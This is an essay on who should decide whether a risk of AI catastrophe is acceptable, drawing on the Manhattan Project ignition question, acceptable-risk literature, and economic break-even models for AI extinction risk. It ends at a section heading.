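# Who should decide whether a risk of AI catastrophe is acceptable

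## Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it

Many people who work on advanced artificial intelligence, including some at the companies building it, think the technology carries a chance of catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. There is no settled view on who should decide whether to go ahead despite that chance. Since the 1970s, writers on nuclear power, industrial chemicals and similar hazards have argued that such a decision involves two jobs, estimating how likely a harm is and choosing whether to accept that chance for the sake of the benefits. On this view, being good at the first job gives a person no special say in the second. The view combines several claims, some of which are much better supported than others.

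### Compton's limit

A case from the Second World War involved both estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb started this reaction, and the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to sustain itself, it would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme.

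The public heard of this in 1959, when the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the key passage. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in one million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the work continued.

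*When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a late 2023 essay by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, works out how many deaths such a limit amounts to. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. Multiplying that by three in a million gives roughly 7,000 deaths "in expectation", meaning the average toll if the same gamble were run many times. Also counting people not yet born raises the total to 30 million, using the essay's lowest estimate of ten trillion future people.

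Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought the whole story was wrong. After a radiation physicist revived Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe wrote in 1976, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan in a 1991 interview, reported in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had worked through the problem in 1942, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly persuaded Teller and Oppenheimer. Bethe said Compton never saw those calculations or the better ones that followed.

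The later calculations compare the rate at which fusion adds energy to the heated air with the rate at which radiation carries energy away. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin found that the losses exceed the gains at any temperature, so the fire goes out. This kind of comparison gives a margin of safety but not a probability, and it is hard to see how anyone would have got three in a million from it. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, dates the written version to August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, and the government kept it classified until 1973.

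Bethe's wording grew firmer with time. Soon after the war, Time magazine reported Bethe telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Bethe (1946) called existing bombs safe "by enormous margins" but wanted a fresh check before anyone tested an improved design. Even so, Bethe was right about the physics. In 1975, Batzel, then director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had the question reopened. The staff assumed reaction rates well above anything measured and an explosion larger than any real one, and in their calculations the reaction still died out in a tiny fraction of a second.

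It is unclear whether Compton ever set the limit. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of an interview there was. Bethe believed that Buck, who had no scientific training, had misunderstood. AI Impacts notes that Compton lived for three years after the article and never disputed it, but his silence is weak evidence. The limit is best described as reported, and it is the only one on record for this danger.

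The two accounts also differ on Compton's role. In Buck's account, he oversaw both the calculation and the limit. In Bethe's, a handful of theorists did the calculation while Compton, at some distance, kept worrying. In both, a small group of physicists and officials estimated the risk and accepted it in secret, so nobody outside the group knew there was a risk to accept.

### Two questions

Bethe and Compton, as Buck reports him, disagree about how likely the bomb was to ignite the air, which is a question about the physics of nitrogen. Setting a limit on that chance means deciding how large a risk is worth taking.

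Compton's reported reasons for the limit include no physics. According to Buck, Compton said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, this ranking of two terrible outcomes would forbid any chance of extinction, however small, yet the limit is above zero. Setting it there meant weighing a very small chance of everyone's death against the danger of losing the war, and no measurement of nuclear reactions could have determined how to weigh them. If Bethe was right that the chance was zero, there was no risk to accept or reject.

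A group of physicists edited a paper in 1999 because of the same distinction. Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was about to start a new particle collider, and after press reports raised the possibility that it might destroy the planet, the laboratory's director asked a committee to investigate. According to AI Impacts, the first version of the committee's paper described its upper bounds on the probability as "a comfortable margin of error". In the final version, the committee dropped the phrase and wrote that they "do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". A parallel paper from CERN, the European physics laboratory, kept its description of a bound of two in a hundred million as "safe and stringent". The physicist Adrian Kent replied that such a bound allows an expected 120 deaths over ten years, and that nobody would permit an experiment certain to kill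 120 people. Kent took the bound as given and objected to calling it "safe".

The vocabulary needs some care, because "risk" has several technical meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five. One is simply the probability of an unwanted event. Another, now standard in many fields, is the probability multiplied by the severity, which is how 2.3 billion lives and three in a million become 7,000 deaths. The multiplication is convenient, but it treats a tiny chance of killing everyone as exactly as bad as killing 7,000 people for certain, and plenty of people would deny that. It is safer to keep the parts side by side:

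- A **risk** is the chance of a harm taken together with how bad the harm would be.
- A **risk estimate** is a judgment of how likely a given harm is and how severe it would be.
- An **acceptance decision** is the choice to go ahead with an option despite its risk, in preference to the other options available.

### Why no single number is acceptable everywhere

The mention of other options comes from a report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered at the end of the 1970s. Regulators at the time badly wanted a single figure for acceptable risk that would apply across technologies, because it would give engineers a design target and let an agency's technical staff check compliance without reopening the political debate each time.

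In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that no "single all-purpose number" expresses the risk a society finds acceptable. They argued that accepting a risk always means choosing among options, and that the best choice depends on what the options are, what people believe about them and what people value. If any of these changes, a different option may be best, with a different level of risk. They compared professional judgment, historical precedent and formal analysis as ways of choosing, and found that none was value-free.

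Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, uses driving to argue that people's choices don't reveal a fixed level of danger they find acceptable. A person who decides to drive somewhere accepts the danger only as part of the trip. The same person may take on more danger by overtaking a slow car, if the time saved seems worth it, or may delay the journey home until the bars have closed and the drunk drivers have gone. Fischhoff thought the phrase "acceptable level of risk" so misleading that people might do better to avoid it.

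An **acceptable risk** is the risk that comes with the option judged best after considering all its benefits and drawbacks. A large risk can therefore be acceptable if every alternative is worse, and even a tiny risk can be unacceptable if a safer option would bring the same benefits. British safety regulators prefer the term "tolerable" for a risk that people live with for its benefits, provided someone keeps it under control.

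Whether Compton's limit was reasonable depended partly on what might happen if the physicists stopped. In 1942, they feared that Germany might build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, though the war against Japan was still going on. The chance of igniting the atmosphere had not changed since 1942, but stopping no longer risked letting Germany get the bomb first. A limit that was reasonable in 1942 might therefore have been too generous by the summer of 1945, and recalculating the physics would not have shown this.

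Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has a large say in the result. Fischhoff and colleagues thought the definition of the problem controlled many of these decisions. For a technology that might cause a catastrophe, choosing between building it now and never building it is quite different from having the further option of building it ten years later.

### The argument in five steps

Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), written under the auspices of the US National Academy of Sciences, is an early and influential statement of the division of labour between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. The book treats the two tasks in separate chapters, "Measuring risk" and "Judging safety". In *Public safety*, an editorial that year in *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, Harold L. Davis applied this division to scientists, writing that they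 "can only measure or estimate risk" and that it is then up to the public or its representatives to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Davis argued from the limits of science to the rights of the public in two sentences. The argument has five steps when spelled out and extended to AI, and each could fail for a different reason.

1. *An estimate of a risk does not settle whether to accept it.* This fails where the estimate is so low, or so high, that every reasonable set of values leads to the same choice.
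2. *What settles the matter includes value judgments.* This fails if some neutral method can pick the best option from the facts alone.
3. *Skill at estimating gives no authority over those judgments.* This fails if the people who estimate well also judge better what is worth risking, or if nobody can make the estimate without making the value judgments along the way.
4. *The authority belongs to the public, or to those exposed to the harm.* This fails if someone else has a stronger claim, or if no workable procedure would let these people exercise theirs.
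5. *All of this holds for AI catastrophe.* This fails if AI differs from earlier hazards in a way that undoes one of the other steps.

The claim about skill came under attack early. Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, records that most of the American government reports on cancer risk in the preceding years had adopted Lowrance's division and treated estimating risk as objective work for scientists. She adds that Lawrence McCray, who directed a National Academy of Sciences study of the subject, called the premise behind a clean separation "naive". Lynn herself interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists. Among those working for government, 69% agreed that a substance shown conclusively to cause tumours in animals should count as a carcinogen that threatens humans, compared with 27% of those working for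 industry. The interviews can't show whether people's jobs shaped their opinions or the reverse. But they do suggest that a regulator who asked for "the science" would have received a different estimate depending on whose scientists did the work, and some value judgments with it.

Fischhoff and colleagues took a middle position. They thought that debates go much better when participants try to separate facts from values, but that a clean separation is often impossible. If values have already influenced an estimate, experts cannot claim to supply only facts, and the public cannot treat the estimate as a purely factual starting point for its decision.

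Even if physicists have no special authority to accept a risk of igniting the atmosphere, it does not follow that anyone else in particular has it. Davis gave that authority to "the public or its representatives", which in 1945 would have meant Americans and their government. But the risk fell on everyone alive, including neutrals, enemies and children, and arguably on everyone who might have been born later, so an American vote would have represented only a small part of the people exposed.

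Fischhoff's 1994 proposal gives more weight to the people exposed to a risk than most proposals do. A technology would be acceptable to society only if its benefits outweighed its risks for every member, so a large gain for many people could not justify a ruinous loss for a few. But Fischhoff did not think everyone could be asked, because getting an informed answer from one person takes a long interview and some technologies expose the whole planet. He admitted that the public could not apply the standard themselves, even though it was meant to serve them. Others would have to apply it on their behalf, so someone must still decide who those others should be.

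AI Impacts reports a 2022 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The lower figure is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit. The survey collected opinions, whereas the Los Alamos physicists could calculate how quickly hot air loses energy and check their theory against the stars. When AI Impacts wrote, AI researchers had no agreed method for calculating the chance of catastrophe, so the work of estimating the risk was still unfinished.

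## What a probability of catastrophe leaves undecided

Even if everyone agreed that building advanced AI carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, they could still disagree about whether to build it, and none of them would have to be mistaken. Writing the choice as a gamble shows what they would disagree about.

### The break-even risk

Declining the gamble keeps the world roughly as it is, which has some value V0. Taking it leads either to success, with value V1, or to catastrophe, with value Vc. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of the gamble is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

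(1 − p) × V1 + p × Vc

Taking the gamble is better than declining it when this average is greater than V0. Solving for p gives:

p < (V1 − V0) / (V1 − Vc)

The fraction on the right is the **break-even risk**, the probability of catastrophe at which taking the gamble and declining it are equally good. The numerator is how much better success would be than the present, and the denominator is how much better success would be than catastrophe.

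If extinction counts as zero, the fraction simplifies to 1 − V0/V1. For someone who thinks success would make the world 50% better, V1 is 1.5 times V0 and the break-even risk is one in three. For someone who expects a 2% improvement, it is about 2%. If both put the risk at 10%, the first should go ahead and the second should refuse.

Counting extinction as zero is a choice. Some catastrophes might leave survivors with lives worth living, and others might be worse than extinction. If success is again worth 1.5 times the present, the break-even risk rises from 33% to 50% when the catastrophe leaves a world half as good as today's. It falls to 20% when the catastrophe leaves a world as far below zero as today's is above it.

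A forecaster who estimates p has therefore supplied one number out of several. The acceptance decision also depends on:

- how much better than the present a success would be
- how bad the catastrophe would be
- whose welfare counts, and whether that includes people not yet born
- how much weight welfare gets if it comes later
- what would happen if the project did not go ahead now
- whether averaging over outcomes is the right way to choose at all.

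Some of these are partly factual. An economist can try to predict how fast AI would make incomes grow, and a doctor can try to predict how long people would live. But two people who accept both predictions may still disagree about how much better a richer, longer life would be.

### How much is extra wealth worth?

Economists have tried to estimate these inputs for AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from the value Americans put on staying alive. A typical estimate is about $250,000 for a year of life, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

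In the simplest version of the model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that society uses it. Another year of use gains society 10% of a year's consumption. When a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the expected loss from the extinction risk is 6% of a year's consumption, so society should continue. As people get richer, though, another dollar matters less to them and life becomes more valuable in comparison. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

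How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls off, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, without limit. At 2, there is a ceiling on how much welfare consumption can provide, and each doubling closes half of the remaining distance to it.

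Jones compares three cases in which running the AI carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. With log utility, Jones finds that society should run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold at a total extinction risk of one in three. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk is 2%.

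The estimate still matters a great deal. If the yearly chance is 2%, the loss from one more year is 12% of a year's consumption and the gain is only 10%, so society should never start, even with log utility. Jones describes both yearly figures as "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the model behaves.

A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment society adopts AI. Extinction has a value of zero, so the cutoff is the simplified break-even risk. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the break-even risk is 35% with a coefficient very close to 1, 4.9% with a coefficient of 2 and 1.9% with a coefficient of 3. For the same growth, success is therefore worth 54% more than the present when the break-even risk is 35%, but only 2% more when it is 1.9%.

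If welfare has a ceiling, even infinite wealth does not raise the break-even risk much. With a coefficient of 2, the risk rises from 4.9% to 7.1%. With log utility, which has no ceiling, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result "unappealing" and treats it as a reason to prefer higher coefficients, which economists usually use anyway. That is a sensible way to choose a model, but it means judging the model partly by whether its advice seems right.

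If AI also halves death rates, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the break-even risk rises further, to 29% with a coefficient of 2 and 26.5% with a coefficient of 3. Extra years of life are the same kind of benefit as the years that extinction would take away, so the limit on how much money can improve people's lives doesn't apply to them.

Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born later, and gives less weight to welfare that comes later. If AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight makes the planner more cautious. With a coefficient of 2 and infinite wealth, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears. But if AI also halves death rates, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%. This is because birth rates stay fixed in the model, so fewer deaths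 make the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts the additional people as a gain. Someone who doesn't think a larger population makes the world better would reject counting them that way, whatever they thought about AI.

### A much lower answer

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a far more cautious result with a similar model. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) A benevolent planner chooses for humanity between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and handing control of the economy to AI. If the AI's goals match human welfare, growth jumps to 30% a year, but if they don't, everyone dies at once. In the main case, where the coefficient is 1.5 and welfare loses 3% of its weight each year, the planner hands over control only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

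Their planner accepts almost no risk, even though their AI brings much faster growth than Jones's and their coefficient is lower than 2, both of which should make the planner bolder. The explanation is the value of life. They set welfare at zero for a person at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. With a coefficient of 1.5, a person at today's level already has more than 99% of the welfare that any amount of money could bring, so success can add almost nothing to justify the risk.

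A year of life in this model is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's. Using six instead of 430, with growth, discounting and the coefficient unchanged, raises the break-even risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Better forecasts of how AI systems will behave would not help to choose between those two answers.

Economists also estimate the value of life from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to be a little safer. These estimates might help in choosing the inputs, since a figure of 430 years of consumption is hard to reconcile with them. But they measure people's preferences about small risks to their own lives. Growiec and Prettner warn that their method applies to human extinction a number that describes how individuals spread their spending over time, and they call this "uncharted territory". Experts cannot determine from the measurements whether to apply that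 number to extinction.

Their main formula leaves out population size, so it measures the welfare of an average person. They show that counting everyone instead amounts to using a lower discount rate, as long as AI does not change how fast the population grows. At a discount rate of 3% a year, people in the distant future count for so little that the planner would even accept certain human extinction in return for fast growth until then, if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. Everything after that date makes up about 0.28% of the discounted value of the future, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything today. If the discount rate is 0.2% a year, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction falls to 0.08%.

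Growiec and Prettner also doubt that anything like a benevolent planner will make the choice. They expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make it, and think these people are unusually willing to run such risks. They suggest a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 or less as a rough stand-in for these people's preferences. At a coefficient of 1, which corresponds to log utility, and with the other inputs unchanged, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction.

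### Counting only people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence let them stay as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

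Most of that comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or one in three. So two people who both want to live as long as possible could accept very different risks because they disagree about medicine.

Bostrom does not claim that only existing people matter, and leaves the weighing of future generations for later work. Some readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to the starting point. One pointed out that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that adding up years of life misses this. The same reader thought the surgery comparison put a planner in charge and ignored the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That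 seems right, and it applies to all these models. A break-even risk shows which choice fits a given set of values, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to choose those values.

| Work | Whose welfare | Future people | What success brings | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, coefficient near 1 | Everyone alive at each date | Counted, with a discount | 10% growth | 35% |
| Jones, coefficient 2 | Everyone alive at each date | Counted, with a discount | 10% growth | 4.9% |
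| Jones, coefficient 2 | Everyone alive at each date | Counted, with a discount | 10% growth and lives twice as long | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner, coefficient 1.5 | The average person | Counted, with a discount | 30% growth | 0.28% |
| Bostrom | People alive now | Left out | 20 more years of life | 33% |
| Bostrom | People alive now | Left out | A lifespan of 1,400 more years | 97% |

The 5 to 10% that the median AI researcher gave in the 2022 survey is above some of these limits and below others. This is true even of Jones's figures alone, which run from 1.9% to 35%, so it doesn't depend on the extreme rows. Those rows arguably use inputs that few people would accept, such as valuing a year of life at centuries of income or giving future generations no weight.

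A much lower estimate could settle the matter, at least if the only alternative were never to build the technology. At a risk of three in a million, the limit Compton reportedly set, going ahead is better than abstaining in every row of the table. The main exception would be someone who gives the distant future full weight and expects AI to make people wealthier but not to extend their lives.

### When the alternative is waiting

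All the figures above compare building AI now with never building it. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until further work can no longer make the technology safer, and that calculations like these apply only from that point.

Suppose that waiting would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 0.5%. If success has value V1 and extinction has value zero, going ahead now is worth 0.95 × V1, and waiting is worth 0.995 × V1 minus any losses from the delay. Waiting is better if those losses are less than 0.045 × V1, or 4.5% of the value of success. They include benefits that arrive later, deaths in the meantime, and harm from any other dangers that AI would have helped to remove.

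This can reverse the choice even if a person's values stay the same. Someone who thinks success would be worth 1.5 times the present has a break-even risk of 33% against abstaining, so they should go ahead at a 5% risk if the only alternative is never to do so. Suppose they could also wait, which would lose 1% of the value of success. Waiting is worth 0.985 × V1, so going ahead now is at least as good only if the immediate risk is 1.5% or less, which makes a 5% risk too high.

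How long it is worth waiting to cut the risk of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points depends on whose lives count. Bostrom assumes that existing people die at a rate of one in 40 a year, and that each of them loses the chance of a 1,400-year life. Under his formula, cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% justifies a wait of at most 1.9 years. To achieve that in time, safety researchers would have to remove about 70% of the remaining risk every year. If success would instead bring a million years of good lives, all of which count equally, the same cut would justify a wait of about 45,000 years. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003, when he argued that very long delays could be best for someone who counts future people, if they made extinction less likely.

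The preferred wait is also sensitive to smaller changes in values. In one of Bostrom's cases, the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. Every row below uses this forecast and keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption about value | Best time to launch |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Immediately |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | After 29 years |
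| Life after success is twice as good | Immediately |
| Extra years matter less to someone who already has many | After 4.4 years |

Most of the waits Bostrom recommends are shorter than ten years, and some end while the danger is still large. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, then under the assumptions of the last row the best plan is to wait 8.4 years and launch when the risk is about 21%. He thinks a pause would be most useful after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous but before they release it widely, because researchers could then test that system. If the tests are useful, it is better to launch when the results are good than to fix a date in advance.

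Other work on timing gives mixed support. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. Houlden (2024) extended the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error in the results and said that, with the error corrected, pauses were worthwhile in some cases.

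Waiting might not work. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways for a pause to go wrong. It might come too early, or shift the work to less careful developers or the military. Computing power might accumulate during the pause and make later progress dangerously sudden, or a short pause might become a permanent ban. If the wait in the earlier example had only a one in three chance of cutting the risk, and otherwise changed nothing, it would be worth 1.5% of the value of success instead of 4.5%. If it could also make matters worse, it would be worth even less. People with opposite values can usefully argue about these chances, since both sides need to estimate them.

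### Is expected value the right rule?

All of these calculations rank the options by their average outcome. Many people reject that rule for a choice of this kind, just as they would refuse to equate Compton's limit with 7,000 certain deaths. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. But extinction, unlike the loss of 10% of the population, would leave no one to rebuild.

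The formula can account for part of this objection. Someone who cares about future people can include them in the loss from extinction, which then becomes much larger than the loss of everyone alive. Any remaining aversion to ruin needs a different rule. Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary argument that people should fear shared dangers more than equal individual ones, since a family can survive the death of one member. They suggest a higher discount rate would cover this, but that doesn't seem to work for immediate extinction, because raising the rate from 3% to 5% barely changes their 0.28% figure.

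Averages also leave out who bears the risk and who gains. Suppose again that success would add 20 years to every life. A person with 60 years left should accept a risk of at most 25%, while a person with ten years left should accept up to 67%. Launching at a risk of 33%, the break-even point for someone with 40 years left, would therefore expose younger people to more risk than they should accept. Both Bostrom and Jones expect poorer people to accept more risk than richer people because the poor have more to gain from higher living standards.

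Appeals to fairness can support either an earlier or a later launch, though. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose by it. He also considers the view that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. On that view, the young have the strongest claim to protection, so the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old age would be far better after a successful launch, but many people would accept it.

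These are good objections to expected value, but every rule that might replace it also requires value judgments, so the estimate still cannot settle the choice. One cautious rule would give the chance of success less than its full weight, for example by squaring it. For someone who thinks success is worth 1.5 times the present, this lowers the break-even risk from 33% to 18%. But the forecast gives no basis for deciding whether to square the chance, cube it or leave it alone. Another rule would forbid any project whose chance of causing extinction is above a fixed limit, but somebody would have to choose the limit.

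A rule that compares options only by their worst possible outcomes uses no probabilities, but someone must still decide which dangers are remote enough to ignore. If advanced AI could end in extinction and declining to build it could not, the rule means rejecting AI however good the odds are. But a world without advanced AI could also end in extinction, through a war or an engineered disease. If both dangers count, the worst outcome is the same either way, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either option.

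Fischhoff proposes that a technology should leave every member of society better off, which deals with fairness more directly. Applying this standard still requires knowing what each person would gain and lose by their own values. In the example of 20 extra years, the risk could be no higher than the lowest limit anyone set. That might be the 25% limit of the person with 60 years left, or close to zero if someone else saw almost nothing to gain from a longer life.

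## Three methods for setting an acceptable level

Engineers, doctors and regulators routinely set limits on risk without agreeing on what a human life is worth or how much the future matters. Fischhoff and colleagues grouped their methods into three: trusting the judgment of professionals, copying the balance of risk and benefit that society struck in the past, and working out the best option by formal analysis. The same hazard can be acceptable under one method but not another.

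### Professional judgment

An engineer who designs a bridge follows a design code, adds the safety margins that colleagues regard as normal, and adjusts for the site and the client's budget. The engineer rarely calculates how many deaths a year would be acceptable. The acceptable level is whatever risk remains in the finished bridge, and often nobody writes it down.

Some industries write down the level of risk they accept. A former ExxonMobil risk assessor describes the practice in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Assessors place each danger on a coloured grid of likelihood against severity. Managers may tolerate an orange danger while they arrange repairs, but a red one can mean shutting down the plant. In well-run American oil and gas companies,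 the largest risk that managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death.

Whoever decided where orange ends and red begins made a value judgment about how much production to give up for a given gain in safety. Professionals learn such trade-offs as part of doing the job well, and may not recognise them as trade-offs. The results tend to suit the profession and its paying clients more than the people who live beside the plant. The former assessor says companies try everything to avoid reaching the point of a shutdown, "often including motivated reasoning".

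Still, professionals know details that no formula includes, and good ones can adapt to unusual cases. The method works best when the professional deals directly with the person who bears the risk and later sees how the decision turned out, as a family doctor does.

### Bootstrapping and Starr's study

Fischhoff and colleagues called the second method **bootstrapping**. It starts from a record of risks people have lived with, such as accident statistics, existing laws or the level of some natural hazard. The reasoning is that if society has tolerated a certain risk for a certain benefit, a new technology with the same risk and benefit should be acceptable too.

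The model for this approach is *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), in which the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from American accident records how much risk people accept in return for a given benefit. He measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure. For activities people choose, such as hunting and skiing, he measured the benefit by how much money a participant spends. For activities people can hardly avoid, such as living with electric power, he measured it by how much the activity contributes to a person's income. Levels of risk inferred this way from what people do are called **revealed preferences**.

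Starr drew three tentative conclusions from the data. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable. People also seemed to judge other dangers against the death rate from disease.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's curves to his own data and got different results. For voluntary activities, the risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit. The involuntary curve was based on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, the remaining three gave roughly a sixth power. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 on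 the voluntary curve and about 64 on the involuntary one. Curves that differ this much in steepness cross, so the gap between them varies with the benefit, and Otway and Cohen considered any particular figure for it speculative.

Part of the evidence for the third power came from miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their wages. But a miner would earn something even in a safe job. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the ordinary work, the relationship became almost linear. They also noted that large coal mines generally paid more than small ones and had fewer accidents, the opposite of what you would expect if the extra pay were mainly compensation for danger.

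The benefits were no easier to measure. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen got at most $100 from the industry's share of national output. They claimed only that both figures were defensible. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, choosing one figure over the other changes the acceptable level of risk by a factor of 1,000. Starr reported a gap of the same size between voluntary and involuntary risks.

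Whoever sorts activities into voluntary and involuntary also decides which of two very different limits will apply to each. Driving is listed as involuntary in Starr's data, though many people would call it a choice.

### From accepted to acceptable

Even with better data, the revealed-preference method would need a separate argument to get from what people have accepted to what they ought to accept. Revealed preferences do have an advantage, as Otway and Cohen acknowledge, because they come from decisions with actual consequences rather than from answers given in a laboratory. But a person can live with a risk without having accepted it in any sense that would justify imposing it on others.

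Most shipyard workers who breathed asbestos dust in the 1940s did not know how dangerous it was. A miner in a town with one employer may know the danger but have nowhere else to work. In both cases, the death rate is weak evidence of what the workers would have agreed to with better information or more options. Otway and Cohen add that people often take risks for reasons such as prestige, which a comparison of deaths and dollars leaves out.

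Averages can also obscure who accepted the risk. Starr included the Vietnam War and found that its risk of death was close to the risk from disease for American society as a whole, but about ten times the normal death rate for men of military age. Many of these men were conscripts, and the voters and officials who sent them faced no such danger. Bootstrapping from a record like this treats the old arrangement as a standard, so it favours whoever did well under it.

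Starr also assumed that past preferences last long enough to guide future policy, but societies have repeatedly tightened their rules on hazards they once tolerated. For example, an official following the method in 1900 would have used the factory deaths of the 1890s to justify those of the next decade.

Starr trusted the record mainly because he thought society had reached acceptable balances through trial, error and correction. This fairly describes how boilers and aircraft became safer, but it requires survivors who can study an accident and change the design. An accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to correct the design, so the absence of such accidents so far does not show that society has found the right balance for them.

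### Formal analysis

The third method is to analyze the whole decision explicitly. In cost-benefit analysis, an analyst lists the options, predicts the consequences of each, weights them by their probabilities and converts everything into money. The best option is the one whose benefits exceed its costs by the most. Decision analysis is similar, but replaces money with the preferences of a particular decision-maker, whom the analyst interviews about how good or bad each outcome would be. In both cases, the acceptable level of risk is the risk of the best option. The break-even calculations for AI are a simple form of this method.

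The great merit of formal analysis is that it makes many value judgments visible. An opponent can find the figure used for the value of a life and dispute it. Other judgments are harder to see, starting with which options to list. Consequences that are difficult to price, such as the loss of a language or a landscape, may be left out. When analysts value safety by what people will pay for it, rich people's safety counts for more because they can pay more. And a project can be judged acceptable even if one town takes all the risk and another takes all the profit.

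Decision analysis has a further difficulty when the decision belongs to a whole society, because the analyst has to work from somebody's preferences, and in practice these tend to be the client's. Both versions favour organisations that can afford analysts. Opponents without the money or training to check several hundred pages of calculations may have to take them on trust.

### Seven criteria

Fischhoff and colleagues compared the methods against seven criteria. A good method should be:

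- comprehensive, covering uncertainty and conflicts of value as well as the known facts
- logically sound
- practical, with real problems, people and budgets
- open to evaluation by outsiders
- politically acceptable
- compatible with existing institutions
- conducive to learning, so that later decisions improve.

None of the three methods does well on all seven criteria. Professional judgment is practical and fits existing institutions, but outsiders find it hard to examine. Bootstrapping takes little effort and looks fair because it treats new hazards like old ones, but its central inference is weak. Formal analysis can in principle cover everything and make the reasoning explicit, but a complete analysis of a large technology may take more time and knowledge than anyone has.

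The criteria also conflict, so choosing a method means deciding which failings matter least. A method may fit easily into existing institutions because it leaves them unchallenged, and a logically sound analysis may lead to a recommendation that voters will not accept.

Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that the choice of method is political. Each method tends to represent certain interests and lead to certain kinds of answer, so adopting one partly settles who should decide and what should count. A regulator who announces that engineers will set the level, or that the level will match existing industries, has already made much of the acceptance decision.

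### The collider

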